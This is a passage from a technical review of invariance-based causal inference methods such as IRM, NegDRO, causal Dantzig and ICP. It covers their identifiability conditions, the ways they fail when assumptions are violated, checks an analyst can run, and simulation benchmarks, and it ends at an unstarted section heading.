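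Let d be the number of observed covariates and r the rank of the representation, the number of independent features it keeps. The theorem requires more than d − r + d/r environments in "linear general position". This means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Under these conditions, if a rank-r representation has the same optimal linear predictor in every training environment, that predictor is also optimal in every other environment the model allows.

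The theorem doesn't require Gaussian data, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention, and the sets of environments that aren't varied enough have measure zero. But it can require many environments. With 20 covariates, it requires more than 12 for a representation of rank 10 and more than 39 for one of rank 1. In Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations with 20 covariates, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the coefficients more accurately than ordinary regression or ICP.

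IRM can fail when there are too few environments, even with only two covariates. Suppose there is no hidden confounding, and the noise variances for exposure and the score are (4, 1) in one environment and (1, 4) in the other. IRM then returns coefficients of about (0.86, 0.17). The regression of Y on the single feature 0.86X₁ + 0.17X₂ has slope 1 in both environments, so the constraint holds, and the risks of 0.73 and 0.81 are lower than the causal coefficient's risk of 1. ICP and EILLS find the right answer here because they select whole covariates, not mixtures of them. Adding a third, undisturbed environment fixes the problem for IRM, because this mixture no longer satisfies the constraint.

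Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem does not cover which rank the IRM objective will select or what happens with fewer environments. They answer the second question for a classification model. The label y is +1 or −1, the invariant features have mean yμ_c, and the environmental features have mean yμ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. The analyst sees some function of all the features. If this function is linear and the environments are not degenerate, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of environments exceeds d_e, the number of environmental features. With d_e or fewer environments, and linearly independent means μ_e, it uses the environmental features.

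IRM can fail, for example, with two environmental features of variance 1 whose means are (1, 0) times the label y in one training environment and (0, 1) times y in the other. Neither feature has a stable relationship with the label, but their sum does. Dividing the sum by √2 gives a feature with mean 0.71y and variance 1 in both environments, so the best classifier puts the same weight on it in both. IRM can use this feature to achieve a lower risk than a predictor that ignores it. In a new environment with means (−1, −1) times y, the feature's relationship with the label reverses. A third training environment with means (1, 1) times y would reveal that the feature is unstable, because no non-zero combination of the two original features has the same mean in all three.

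Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that when the environmental features are informative enough, a classifier that uses only those features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor. They expect image data to have far more environmental features than environments.

The apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues, who need only two environments for any number of covariates, comes from different assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume additive interventions, whereas in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues the environments change how Y affects the features, as when the symptom score became twice as sensitive to the illness.

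A more recent paper, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), supports the concern about insufficient variety by proving that recovering the invariant features is statistically impossible when the environments are too alike. But it also finds that fewer environments can be enough when the misleading features vary in only a few directions or in a structured way.

### Failure with nonlinear representations

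In the linear case, each new environment rules out some of the remaining wrong answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this need not happen when the representation can be any function. They construct a representation that behaves differently in two regions:

1. Draw a ball around the typical environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain almost all its data.
2. Inside the balls, keep only the invariant features.
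3. Outside the balls, keep everything, and so predict as ordinary training would.

On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the best invariant one. Its IRMv1 penalty comes only from the few points outside the balls, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows. The analyst would need exponentially many observations to tell the two predictors apart. But in a new environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all the data fall outside the balls. If the relationship between the environmental features and the label is also reversed there, the predictor can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

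The theorem proves that such a predictor exists with a nearly optimal objective value, but not that training a neural network would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. They cite work by Ahuja and colleagues arguing that IRM has an advantage over ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially, which is a serious restriction for a method meant for large changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their result to the penalty on the variance of the risks.

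### The gap between the ideal and the practical objective

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from a standard set of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is below 5, but they flipped it at random for 25% of the images. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label for 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 17.1% accuracy on the test environment, IRMv1 reached 66.9%, and a model that saw only grey images reached 73.0%.

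Kamath and colleagues reduced this problem to two bits, the digit class and the colour, each coded as +1 or −1. They found that a small change in the numbers makes IRMv1 fail. For example, it fails when the label noise is 10% instead of 25%, and the colour disagrees with the label for 20% of images in one training environment and 25% in the other. The table gives the predictions in this case for an image with digit class +1. The loss is half the squared error.

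| Method | Prediction, colour +1 | Prediction, colour −1 | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, unlimited λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour even more than ordinary training does, and increasing λ makes this worse.

Let p and q be the predictions in the two colour columns, with the signs reversed for digit class −1. IRMv1 requires the average product of the prediction and its error to be zero. This average is linear in the share of images with the wrong colour, so two environments determine all the solutions. Either p = q, in which case the model ignores colour and both predictions are 0 or 0.8, or p + q = 1.25, in which case the predictions are 0.96 and 0.29.

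The solution that uses colour passes because its errors cancel. At 20%, the average label is 0.95 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.38 when it doesn't. The predictions are slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rare one, and the average product is zero. The ideal objective applies to each case separately, which rules out this solution. Adding environments in which the colour disagrees with the label for less than 28% of images does not help IRMv1, because the same solution still has the lowest total loss.

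The failure occurs whenever the label noise is below about 14.6%, so the original choice of 25% happened to avoid it. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the images, the failure was milder than the theory predicts. IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on the original problem and roughly matched it on the modified one.

They identify two further weaknesses, which also affect the ideal objective. In one example, two covariates each give an invariant predictor. The first predictor's loss is 0.47 in every environment, and the second's is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM chooses the second predictor, although its worst-case loss across all environments is higher. The second weakness is that, in finite samples, chance differences between datasets can leave no useful predictor that is exactly invariant. When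 the practical version enforced the constraint exactly in the two-bit problem, changing the noise rates by at most 0.005 left "always predict zero" as its only solution.

### Repairs and benchmark results

Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring w to be only nearly optimal in each environment, which would help with sampling error, but they leave open how to implement this. For measured covariates, FAIR's opposing networks address the gap between the ideal and practical objectives.

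*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces IRM's condition. In a synthetic regression problem, ordinary training had a test risk of 1.37, and IRMv1 had 1.00 or 0.62, depending on the optimisation method. The new method had 0.54 or 0.46, compared with 0.46 for the best possible invariant predictor. On one version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a test risk of 0.69 with either optimiser, which is the logistic loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half.

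IRM's performance also depends on its starting weights. In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues found that IRM reached 52.5% accuracy on Colored MNIST from random starting weights but 69.7% after a period of ordinary training. They chose the settings for every method based on performance in the test environment, as earlier studies had done, but such data would not be available in a real application.

IRM's early results on less artificial images were disappointing. Eastwood and colleagues reported that IRM averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training, on five datasets from DomainBed, a standard collection for testing image classifiers in new environments. On photographs from wildlife cameras, IRM had a higher average risk than ordinary training (1.53 against 1.31) and a higher risk at the worst camera, but a lower risk at the 75th and 90th percentiles.

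In 2026, researchers still use IRM, mostly as a baseline or as one component of a larger system. *RMBRec* (2026), a study of recommender systems, calls IRMv1 the most widely adopted version but describes risk extrapolation as more stable and practical. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) also describes risk-variance penalties as more stable, but notes that these methods were designed mainly for classification and had not been adapted to fine-tuning language models that generate text. None of this shows that the penalties generally outperform ordinary training, and the choice between them still depends on the task.

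### Accuracy in new environments is not a causal effect

Even when IRM improves accuracy in new environments, this does not give an estimate of a causal effect. A learned representation is a function of many inputs, and it may be impossible to change one of its features while holding the others fixed. IRMv1 also fixes the coefficient on the representation at 1, so the coefficient gives no information about the size of an effect.

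A stable prediction also doesn't have to run from cause to outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues mention predicting the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray. A classifier might do this equally well in every hospital, but editing the X-ray would not change the tumour. In their numerical example, the rule (0, 1) would rank first by accuracy, although it uses only an effect of Y.

Even with measured covariates, more than one set of them can be invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that adding covariates to the direct causes of Y preserves invariance, as long as none of the added covariates is a descendant of Y. The direct causes are therefore the smallest invariant set, but only if the environments meet two conditions. In a linear model without hidden confounding, this ambiguity is harmless because the extra covariates get a coefficient of zero. A learned representation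 may not have separate coefficients to inspect.

Estimating an effect requires the analyst to specify the treatment and make assumptions about how it was assigned. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) combines this kind of causal estimation with an invariance penalty, which helps the results hold across environments. It generates outcomes under a specified intervention, using a model of how likely each treatment is given the other variables. This model and its assumptions justify interpreting the generated outcomes as results of the intervention.

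## Which assumptions carry the causal conclusion, and what happens when they fail?

Multi-environment methods need the distribution of the covariates to differ across environments, but they need almost everything about how the outcome is generated to stay the same. Most of these requirements concern the noise in the equation for Y, which nobody observes. The data can therefore reveal some violations only indirectly and others not at all.

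### No intervention on the outcome

The causal conclusion requires that the environment affect Y only through the covariates. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also express this in terms of potential outcomes, where Y(x) is the value Y would take if someone set the covariates to x. They require a unit's Y(x) to be the same in every environment, and they assume that a unit's environment is independent of its potential outcomes. A hospital that attracts sicker patients violates the second requirement, even if it treats them exactly as other hospitals would.

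Risk matching and gradient matching both take differences between environments. The noise of Y cancels because it contributes the same amount in every environment. If an environment changes the noise, part of that contribution remains.

Let σ² be the noise variance of Y in the running example. The risk is then

R(b) = σ²(1 − b₂)² + v[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²]

Suppose σ² rises from 1 to 2 in the second environment, while v rises from 1 to 4. The risk difference is

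(1 − b₂)² + 3[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²]

This can't be zero, because b₂ would have to be both 1 and 0. Its smallest value is 0.75, at (0.75, 0.25). Gradient matching returns this vector, and NegDRO approaches it as γ grows. The estimate is wrong, but the gap between the two risks is a warning sign, because it never falls below 0.75 however large γ becomes.

Now suppose σ² falls from 1 to 0.5 instead. The risk difference becomes

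−0.5(1 − b₂)² + 3[(1 − b₁ − b₂)² + b₂²]

which is zero all along an ellipse. The lowest common risk on the ellipse is 0.59, at about (0.71, 0.29), and NegDRO returns this vector for every γ. Even at γ = 0 no other vector has a lower worst-case risk. An analyst who raised γ to see whether the estimate settled down would find perfectly stable coefficients and equal risks, and would have no reason to doubt the result.

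Gradient matching gives a different wrong answer, (1.2, −0.2), where the risks are 1.48 and 0.88. The disagreement between the two methods and the gap between these two risks are both warning signs.

Small violations also harm NegDRO more when σ² falls than when it rises. NegDRO's coefficient on the symptom score tends to 0.016 if σ² rises by 5%, but is 0.11 if σ² falls by 5%. The error is larger after a fall because equal risk then requires 3b₂² = 0.05(1 − b₂)², so the error grows with the square root of the change. Gradient matching has an error of about 0.017 in either case.

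A constant shift in the outcome can do the same damage as extra noise. If the regression has no intercept, adding 1 to everyone's severity in the second environment changes the second moments exactly as raising σ² from 1 to 2 does. Centring each environment's data separately removes the shift, but it also discards any information in the covariates' mean shifts.

Yin and colleagues note that methods for equalising risks often assume equal noise variance, which they describe as a strong version of invariance. Their method, CoCo, doesn't need this assumption, but it requires the noise to be independent of the direct causes of Y, so it assumes no hidden confounding between those causes and Y.

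### Enough heterogeneity

If the environments hardly differ, subtraction leaves almost no information for estimating the causal effect. NegDRO requires enough difference to satisfy the dominance condition, and the causal Dantzig requires the matrix of moment differences to be invertible.

It isn't enough to check that every covariate's variance changed. If the second environment disturbs only exposure, raising its noise variance from 1 to 4, the variances of exposure and the symptom score both rise by 3. The matrix of differences is

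[[3, 3], [3, 3]]

which is singular. Its eigenvalues, which measure the change along two perpendicular directions, are 6 and 0. The score varies more only because it follows exposure.

If the second environment also raises the score's own noise variance from 1 to 1.1, the smaller eigenvalue becomes 0.05. The matrix is then invertible, so the coefficients are identified in principle, but with 10,000 observations in each environment, the causal Dantzig's standard error is about 0.25 for each coefficient. If the score's noise variance rises to 4 instead of 1.1, the standard error for the score's coefficient is 0.01.

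This kind of weakness does show up in the confidence intervals, which can become too wide to be useful for estimation. In a simulation with four covariates and hidden confounding, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the average 95% interval for one coefficient was 11,355 units long with 50 observations in total, and 0.39 with 1,000. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every sample size.

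Penalised methods return a moderate-looking estimate in the same situation, so the weakness is easier to miss. Wang and colleagues simulated two environments with 10,000 observations each and four covariates, one of them an effect of Y. The second environment added noise of variance 2 to that covariate and noise of variance 0, 0.01 or 0.25 to the other three. When the variance for the other three was 0 or 0.01, the causal Dantzig was inaccurate and DRIG moved further from the truth as γ grew. Both were accurate at 0.25. NegDRO came close to the causal coefficient in all three settings.

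That simulation had no hidden confounder. When a cause is confounded and no environment disturbs it, NegDRO returns the confounded slope, so its advantage here depends on an assumption that these data can't test.

Shortening the list of covariates reduces the number of disturbances needed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest running the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and keeping only the covariates it selects. They prove that every direct cause and direct effect of Y has a non-zero coefficient in the population regression if the system is Gaussian, has no feedback loops, and satisfies faithfulness, meaning that no effects cancel each other exactly. Only the selected covariates then need disturbing, but p-values calculated after the selection are no longer valid.

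Berarducci and colleagues point out that a singular matrix leaves the gradient-matching equations with either infinitely many solutions or none. For example, if exposure is the only covariate and has the same variance in both environments, but its covariance with the illness changes, no coefficient can satisfy the equation. Berarducci and colleagues propose adding functions of the covariates, such as splines, until a solution exists. This is reasonable for prediction, but for a causal estimate the missing solution is useful evidence. The causal coefficient always solves the equations under additive interventions, so if there is no solution, some assumption is false.

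Stable residuals don't settle the matter either, because solutions of the gradient-matching equations that aren't causal can have them too.

### Additive changes to the covariates

Additive interventions leave all the equations in place, but real interventions often replace or alter one. The effect on the causal conclusion then depends on which equation changes and on the method.

If the symptom score is set at random in the second environment, and v = 1 for exposure in both environments, the effect is the same as that of shuffling the scores earlier. Gradient matching gives (2, 0), whatever the variance of the imposed scores, and NegDRO gives (1, 0).

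If the second environment also raises the variance of exposure to 4, gradient matching's error shrinks towards zero as the variance of the imposed scores grows. When that variance is 9, gradient matching gives (0.94, −0.18).

Other changes favour gradient matching. Suppose the symptom score starts to respond directly to exposure, so that in the second environment

X₂ = Y + X₁ + ε₂

with v = 1 throughout. The average product of each covariate with the noise of Y stays the same, so gradient matching gives (1, 0). But the vector (1/3, 4/9) now has a risk of 5/9 in both environments, and NegDRO returns it for every γ.

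ICP, EILLS and CoCo compare regressions, so they tolerate any intervention on the covariates, but not a hidden variable that affects a cause. The table compares the population answers for the running example, starting from v = 1 and σ² = 1:

| Second environment | NegDRO, large γ | Gradient matching | EILLS, large penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 4 and σ² = 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) |
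| v = 4 and σ² = 0.5 | (0.71, 0.29) | (1.2, −0.2) | (1, 0) |
| Someone sets the score at random | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| The score also responds to exposure | (0.33, 0.44) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| v = 4, with exposure confounded in both environments | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

No method is right in every row, so an analyst has to choose one based on knowledge of how the environments arose, such as whether a laboratory fixed a variable's value or only disturbed it.

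### Constant confounding

Risk and gradient matching can remove the influence of a hidden confounder only if that influence is the same in every environment. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state this assumption in terms of potential outcomes. They require the covariance between the covariates and Y(0), the outcome with all the covariates set to zero, to be the same in every environment. They describe this loosely as a lack of interaction between the environment and the confounding.

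Consider again a single covariate X with a true effect of 1, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the noise of Y, which has variance 1. The second environment raises the variance of X to 4. It could do this in two ways:

- It adds independent noise of variance 3. The covariance stays at 0.5, and gradient matching gives 1.
- It doubles X, including the part that comes from the hidden variable. The covariance rises to 1, and gradient matching gives 1.17.

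A factory might release pollution that reaches people at random, or a heatwave might double everyone's usual exposure, and the variance of exposure could be the same in both cases. If exposure were unconfounded, the difference between the two cases wouldn't matter to either method.

When X doubles, NegDRO gives an estimate of 1.33, with a risk of 0.78 in both environments, so again there is no sign of a problem. At the gradient-matching estimate, the risks are 0.86 and 0.78, a difference that a large sample could detect.

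If the second environment removes the confounding and also raises the variance to 4, gradient matching gives 0.83, while NegDRO gives exactly 1. Among the coefficients whose risk is equal across environments, NegDRO selects the one with the lowest risk, and the only other such coefficient here has a higher risk.

These errors arise because gradient matching gives one environment's slope a negative weight. With one covariate, the estimate is a weighted sum of the regression slopes in the two environments. When the variance of X rises from 1 in the first environment to 4 in the second, the weights are −1/3 and 4/3. If X doubles, the slopes are 1.5 and 1.25, and the weighted sum is 1.17. If the second environment instead adds independent noise to X, its slope is 1.125 and the weighted sum is exactly 1. The negative weight extrapolates beyond the two slopes to the value they would approach if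 the disturbance grew without limit. This removes confounding that is the same in both environments, but it can also magnify any other difference between the slopes.

Confounding does more damage to methods that assume there is none. ICP's confidence intervals should contain the true value at least 95% of the time. In a simulation with hidden confounders, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that they did so 92% of the time with 50 observations and only 30% with 1,000. These figures exclude the runs in which ICP rejected every subset, which it often did in large samples. In the remaining runs, more data narrowed the intervals but did not correct their bias.

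### Linearity and a constant effect

Gradient matching extrapolates from curved relationships too. Suppose the effect of exposure levels off, so that

Y = X − 0.02X³ + noise

and X is Gaussian with mean zero and no confounding. The regression slope is 0.94 when X has variance 1 and 0.76 when it has variance 4. Gradient matching gives 0.70, which is lower than either, although each slope is a sensible average effect for its own environment.

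The effect must also be the same size in every environment. If exposure raises severity by 1 per unit in one country and by 2 in another, and the variance of exposure is again 1 and 4, gradient matching gives 2.33, which is larger than the effect in either country. NegDRO gives 1.67, where the two countries have equal risk. ICP would reject the regression on exposure because the slopes clearly differ.

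Rothenhäusler and colleagues make slightly stronger potential-outcome assumptions, which require the average effect to be the same for people with different levels of exposure as well as for people in different environments. This would fail if the people who respond most strongly to a pollutant moved away from it.

Curvature is easier to detect than most violations. The analyst can plot the residuals against each covariate, or add squares and cubes of the covariates and see whether the fit improves. These checks cover only the observed range. A curved regression also doesn't prove that the structural equation is curved, because a hidden confounder with a non-Gaussian distribution can make the regression curved even when the true effect is linear.

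### Measurement error

The causal Dantzig tolerates stable measurement error in the covariates if the errors average zero and are independent of each other and of the true values. The error in a covariate subtracts the error variance times the coefficient from that covariate's average product with the residual. This amount is the same in every environment, so it cancels when the method takes differences between environments.

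Equal risk also holds when the covariates have stable errors, because these errors add the same amount to the risk of b in every environment and leave the differences in risk unchanged. NegDRO therefore still recovers the causal coefficient if the environments disturb every covariate enough.

Methods that compare regressions lack this protection. In the earlier example with Y = 2X + noise and a measurement error of variance 1, the slope on the measured covariate is 1 when X has variance 1 and 1.6 when X has variance 4, so ICP would reject X as the full set of causes.

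The protection disappears if measurement quality differs between environments. The true effect is 2, but the causal Dantzig gives 1.5 if the second environment uses a worse instrument, with an error variance of 2 instead of 1, and 3 if it uses a perfect instrument.

With a noise variance of 1 for Y, the risks at the estimate of 1.5 are 3.5 and 6.5. The analyst can tell from that gap that some assumption is wrong, but not which one. Repeated measurements of the same people would be more informative, because the analyst could use them to estimate the error variance in each environment directly.

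Measurement error in the outcome can vary between environments without making gradient matching give the wrong answer, as in the earlier severity example. Unequal risks at the gradient-matching estimate can therefore be harmless if the hospitals differ only in how precisely they record severity.

### Environment labels

All these methods use a label that records which environment each observation came from. Merging the data without the labels leaves a single joint distribution, which isn't enough to identify the causes without further assumptions.

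Any joint distribution of X and Y can be generated by drawing the covariates X first, then drawing Y from its conditional distribution given X. The second step can be written as a structural equation, Y = F(X, U), where U is random and independent of X. This model fits the data perfectly, and in it every covariate that helps to predict Y is a cause of Y. Merging environments doesn't help, because the same construction works for any mixture. A method without environment labels must therefore restrict the form of the equation or use some other information about where the observations came from.

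Yang and colleagues take the first route. They assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal function and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of g₀(X). They then construct synthetic environments from one dataset by reweighting it:

1. Take a candidate rule g, and calculate its prediction and squared error for each unit.
2. For each threshold s, select the units whose predictions are at or below s. Each selection is a synthetic environment.
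3. Subtract the rule's average squared error in the whole dataset from its average in the selection, and multiply by the share of units selected.
4. Square the result and average it over the thresholds. This gives a penalty T(g), which is zero only if the expected squared error is the same at every level of the prediction.
5. Choose the rule that minimises the average squared error plus λT(g).

The thresholds are enough because a rule with the same risk at every threshold also has the same risk under every other reweighting based on its predictions. The causal function meets this condition because its error is ε, which is unrelated to g₀(X).

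The noise assumption allows ε to be correlated with covariates that g₀ doesn't use, so the symptom score can stay in the dataset. It also allows hidden variables, as long as they leave ε independent of g₀(X). In the running example, this condition rules out a hidden confounder of exposure and the illness.

Other rules may pass too, and as λ grows the method chooses the one with the lowest risk. The risk of any rule is

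E[ε²] + E[(g(X) − g₀(X))²] − 2E[g(X)ε]

Because of the last term, a rule that predicts part of the noise can have a lower risk than g₀. Yang and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality assumption that E[g(X)ε] is zero for every rule that passes. The middle term then makes g₀ the unique minimiser.

Orthogonality fails when the variables are jointly Gaussian and least squares differs from the causal function. This happens in the running example at v = 1, where the average product of ε_Y and the predictions of the least-squares rule (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5. The rule's residual is independent of both covariates, so its penalty is zero. It also has the lowest risk, 0.5 compared with 1 for the causal coefficient, so the method returns least squares for every λ. The rival model, in which the symptom score is a cause, produces exactly the same Gaussian data, so the method has no basis for choosing the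 causal coefficient instead.

Yang and colleagues chose non-Gaussian noise for their linear simulation for this reason. In the simulation, X₁ affects Y with a coefficient of 2, X₂ is an effect of Y, and both noise distributions have two separate peaks. At a very large λ, the estimate was close to the causal coefficients, (2, 0).

The causal conclusion comes entirely from the two assumptions about the noise, because the synthetic environments contain no new evidence about interventions. Reweighting changes how common each kind of patient is, but it leaves the distribution of Y given all the covariates unchanged.

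When the environments are labelled, Yang and colleagues apply the penalty separately in each one. Within each environment, the expected squared error must not vary with the prediction, but its level may differ between environments, so the noise variance of Y can change. This version assumes heterogeneity between the environments instead of orthogonality.

For linear rules and Gaussian data with mean zero, this requires the prediction to be uncorrelated with its error in each environment, the same condition as in IRMv1. In the two examples where σ² changes, only (0, 0) and (1, 0) satisfy it. Yang and colleagues exclude constant predictions, which leaves only the causal coefficient. Their version therefore succeeds in both cases where NegDRO and the causal Dantzig failed, but it fails if exposure is confounded.

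### What an analyst can check

Each of the following checks can expose some violations, but each also has a blind spot:

| Check | What it can expose | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of the moment difference, and the width of confidence intervals | Environments that are too similar in some direction | Any change in the noise of Y |
| The gap between risks as NegDRO's γ grows | Outcome noise that rises with the disturbances | Outcome noise that falls |
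| The gap between risks at the gradient-matching estimate | Outcome noise that rises or falls | A symptom score that becomes twice as sensitive to the illness |
| Agreement between NegDRO and gradient matching | Outcome noise that falls | Outcome noise that rises |
| Agreement between estimates from different pairs of environments | Violations that differ between pairs | The same kind of violation in every pair |
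| Constant squared error along the prediction | Noise that depends on the predicted value | Least squares in Gaussian data |

The third check takes almost no work and is worth doing routinely. Under additive interventions, the gradient-matching estimate should have equal risks across environments. The method doesn't force the risks to be equal, so comparing them does test that assumption. The check still misses the case in which the symptom score becomes twice as sensitive to the illness, because the wrong answer, (2, 0), has a risk of 2 in both environments. Comparing that answer with NegDRO's would reveal the problem.

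Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks. When σ² rises from 1 to 2, both approach (0.75, 0.25), and only the unequal risks indicate a problem. Agreement between pairs of environments can also mislead, as in the earlier example with three levels of sensitivity.

For the last check, Yang and colleagues give a formal test of whether a rule's expected squared error is constant across its predictions. The analyst should fit the rule on one part of the data and test it on another. A rejection counts against the rule, but Yang and colleagues stress that a rule can pass without being causal, because orthogonality can't be tested using a single distribution.

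Even data that pass every check can have two explanations. In the original example with v = 1 and v = 4, NegDRO and gradient matching agree on (1, 0), the risks are equal, and the confidence intervals are narrow. But the rival model, in which the symptom score is a cause of the illness, fits the same data if the outcome equation changed between the environments. To choose between these explanations, the analyst needs to know what differed between the environments, or to run an experiment that sets the symptom score directly and see whether the illness changes.

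## How well does it recover known effects in simulations and real experiments?

Researchers test these methods for causal recovery by comparing the estimate with the known true causes or coefficients, and for robust prediction by measuring the error in environments not used for fitting. Most real datasets allow only the second test, because nobody knows the true coefficients.

The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. In the running example, the group DRO answer (0.8, 0.2) is a straight-line distance of 0.28 from the causal coefficient (1, 0), but it predicts better than (1, 0) in every environment with v below 9. A benchmark with test environments up to v = 8 would therefore rank (0.8, 0.2) above (1, 0), even though the group DRO answer gives the symptom score an effect of 0.2 when the true effect is zero.

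### Simulations with additive interventions

Wang and colleagues compared NegDRO with four other causal methods and pooled least squares. They generated the data from these equations:

X₁ = ε₁, X₂ = X₁ + ε₂, X₃ = X₂ + ε₃
Y = X₁ + X₃ + ε_Y
X₄ = Y + ε₄, X₅ = −Y + ε₅

Any further covariates were noise unrelated to Y. The true coefficients were therefore 1 for X₁ and X₃ and 0 for everything else. There were four environments with 5,000 observations each. The first was undisturbed, and the second added noise of variance 9 to each of the first five covariates. The third shifted those covariates by fixed amounts between 1 and 3, and the fourth added a little uniform noise.

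The number of covariates ranged from 5 to 120. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over 200 repetitions and stopped any method that ran for more than 30 minutes.

| Method | Distance from the true coefficients | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| NegDRO | small at every size | within the limit up to 120 covariates |
| EILLS | smallest of all up to 20 covariates | reached the limit at 25 covariates |
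| ICP | large | reached the limit at 20 covariates |
| Causal Dantzig | small with 5 covariates, large with more | within the limit |
| DRIG | small with 5 covariates, large with more | within the limit |

Poor tuning doesn't explain DRIG's failures. Wang and colleagues fixed the penalty at 20 for both NegDRO and EILLS, but for the other methods, including DRIG, they chose whichever setting came closest to the true coefficients, which no analyst with real data could do. ICP's large distance from the true coefficients counts less against it, because its main aim is to list causes.

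We calculate that, with unlimited data, pooled least squares without an intercept would estimate the first five coefficients as (0.62, 0.00, 0.63, 0.20, −0.18), which is 0.60 from the truth. NegDRO with γ = 20 would be within 0.01. In a companion simulation with 20,000 observations per environment, NegDRO's distance from the truth levelled off near 0.05 as γ rose to 25, so almost all of the remaining error came from sampling. EILLS has a faster rate of convergence, which helps to explain why it was more accurate whenever it finished.

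Causal Dantzig and DRIG failed beyond five covariates because no environment disturbed the extra ones. This makes the matrix of moment differences singular, so sampling error dominates the estimate. For the same reason, they were accurate only under the strongest disturbances in the four-covariate test described in the previous section.

These results are good evidence that NegDRO's algorithm works when its assumptions hold. They are weaker evidence that it would beat the alternatives in practice, partly because the data came from exactly the additive model that the theory assumes, with no hidden confounder.

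The other reason is that the larger problem added only irrelevant covariates. A preliminary lasso, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend for causal Dantzig, would probably have removed most of them, leaving a problem close to the five-covariate one, in which causal Dantzig and DRIG did well and EILLS finished in time. A harder test would add more causes and more effects of Y as the number of covariates grows.

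### Simulations with other kinds of intervention

Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this harder kind in 2026. The number of true causes grew with the number of covariates. In small problems, 40% of the covariates were causes, and in problems with 40 covariates, 20 were. The test used ten environments with 500 observations each. The environments could differ in which covariates affected which others, how strongly, and with how much noise, but the equation for Y was the same in all of them.

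NegDRO and causal Dantzig have no guarantee under such interventions, which aren't additive. The comparison also included CoCo, IRM, EILLS, ICP and Bayesian invariant prediction, another method that searches for an invariant subset. Zhang and colleagues used a fast version of their own method, which adds or removes one covariate at a time until no change improves the objective. As the number of covariates grew, this version recovered the causes substantially more accurately than the other methods. It was also the fastest when there were fewer than 50 covariates.

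The size of that advantage partly reflects the design. EILLS, ICP and Bayesian invariant prediction were too slow for the larger problems, so Zhang and colleagues first cut the list of covariates to 15 for EILLS and 10 for the other two. With 30 or more covariates, there were more than 10 true causes, so ICP and Bayesian invariant prediction could not have found them all, and nor could EILLS with 40 or more. CoCo, NegDRO and IRM estimate coefficients without selecting covariates, so it is fairer to judge them by how close their estimates are to the true coefficients than by how often they find exactly the right set of covariates.

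The fast version does not certify that its solution is optimal, which is what makes mixed-integer search attractive. In a separate simulation, though, it was about as accurate as the exact solver and much faster. In another simulation, with 20 variables, the method found exactly the right causes at much smaller sample sizes with ten environments than with two.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the benefit of comparing risks as well as regression coefficients. In their simulation, X₀ causes Y, X₁ is an effect of Y, and eight other covariates are noise. The slope of Y on X₁ is almost exactly 0.5 in both environments, but the risk is about 1 in one and 1.5 in the other. With 500 observations per environment, EILLS often selected X₁ because it compares only the coefficients. ICP, causal Dantzig and Bayesian invariant prediction also had trouble finding the right set of covariates.

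A different set of simulations tested how well methods could identify causes while keeping false positives rare. There were ten covariates, four or five of which were causes. Zhang and colleagues' test and ICP both avoided false causes in more than 95% of runs. Zhang and colleagues' test found more of the true causes than ICP, and both methods found more as the number of environments increased.

When the environments can't identify all the causes, methods that always return an invariant set may return the wrong one. In one example, the true causes are X₁ and X₃, but the set {X₁, X₂} is also invariant. ICP and the test from Zhang and colleagues are designed to list only X₁ here, and they produced few false causes. EILLS and the estimator from Zhang and colleagues usually returned an invariant set, but it was often the wrong one.

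Together, the two large comparisons suggest that no method is best everywhere. NegDRO did well under additive interventions, and a search over subsets did better when the environments changed the covariates' equations. Neither comparison included a hidden confounder, which is the main reason to prefer risk or gradient matching over a search for invariant regressions. The evidence for recovery under confounding comes from smaller simulations, such as Rothenhäusler and colleagues' example with three covariates.

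All these comparisons come from people who developed one of the competing methods. The teams partly overlap, which may reduce the bias. Bühlmann, for example, is an author of the NegDRO paper and of the papers that introduced ICP, causal Dantzig and DRIG.

### A physical system with known causes

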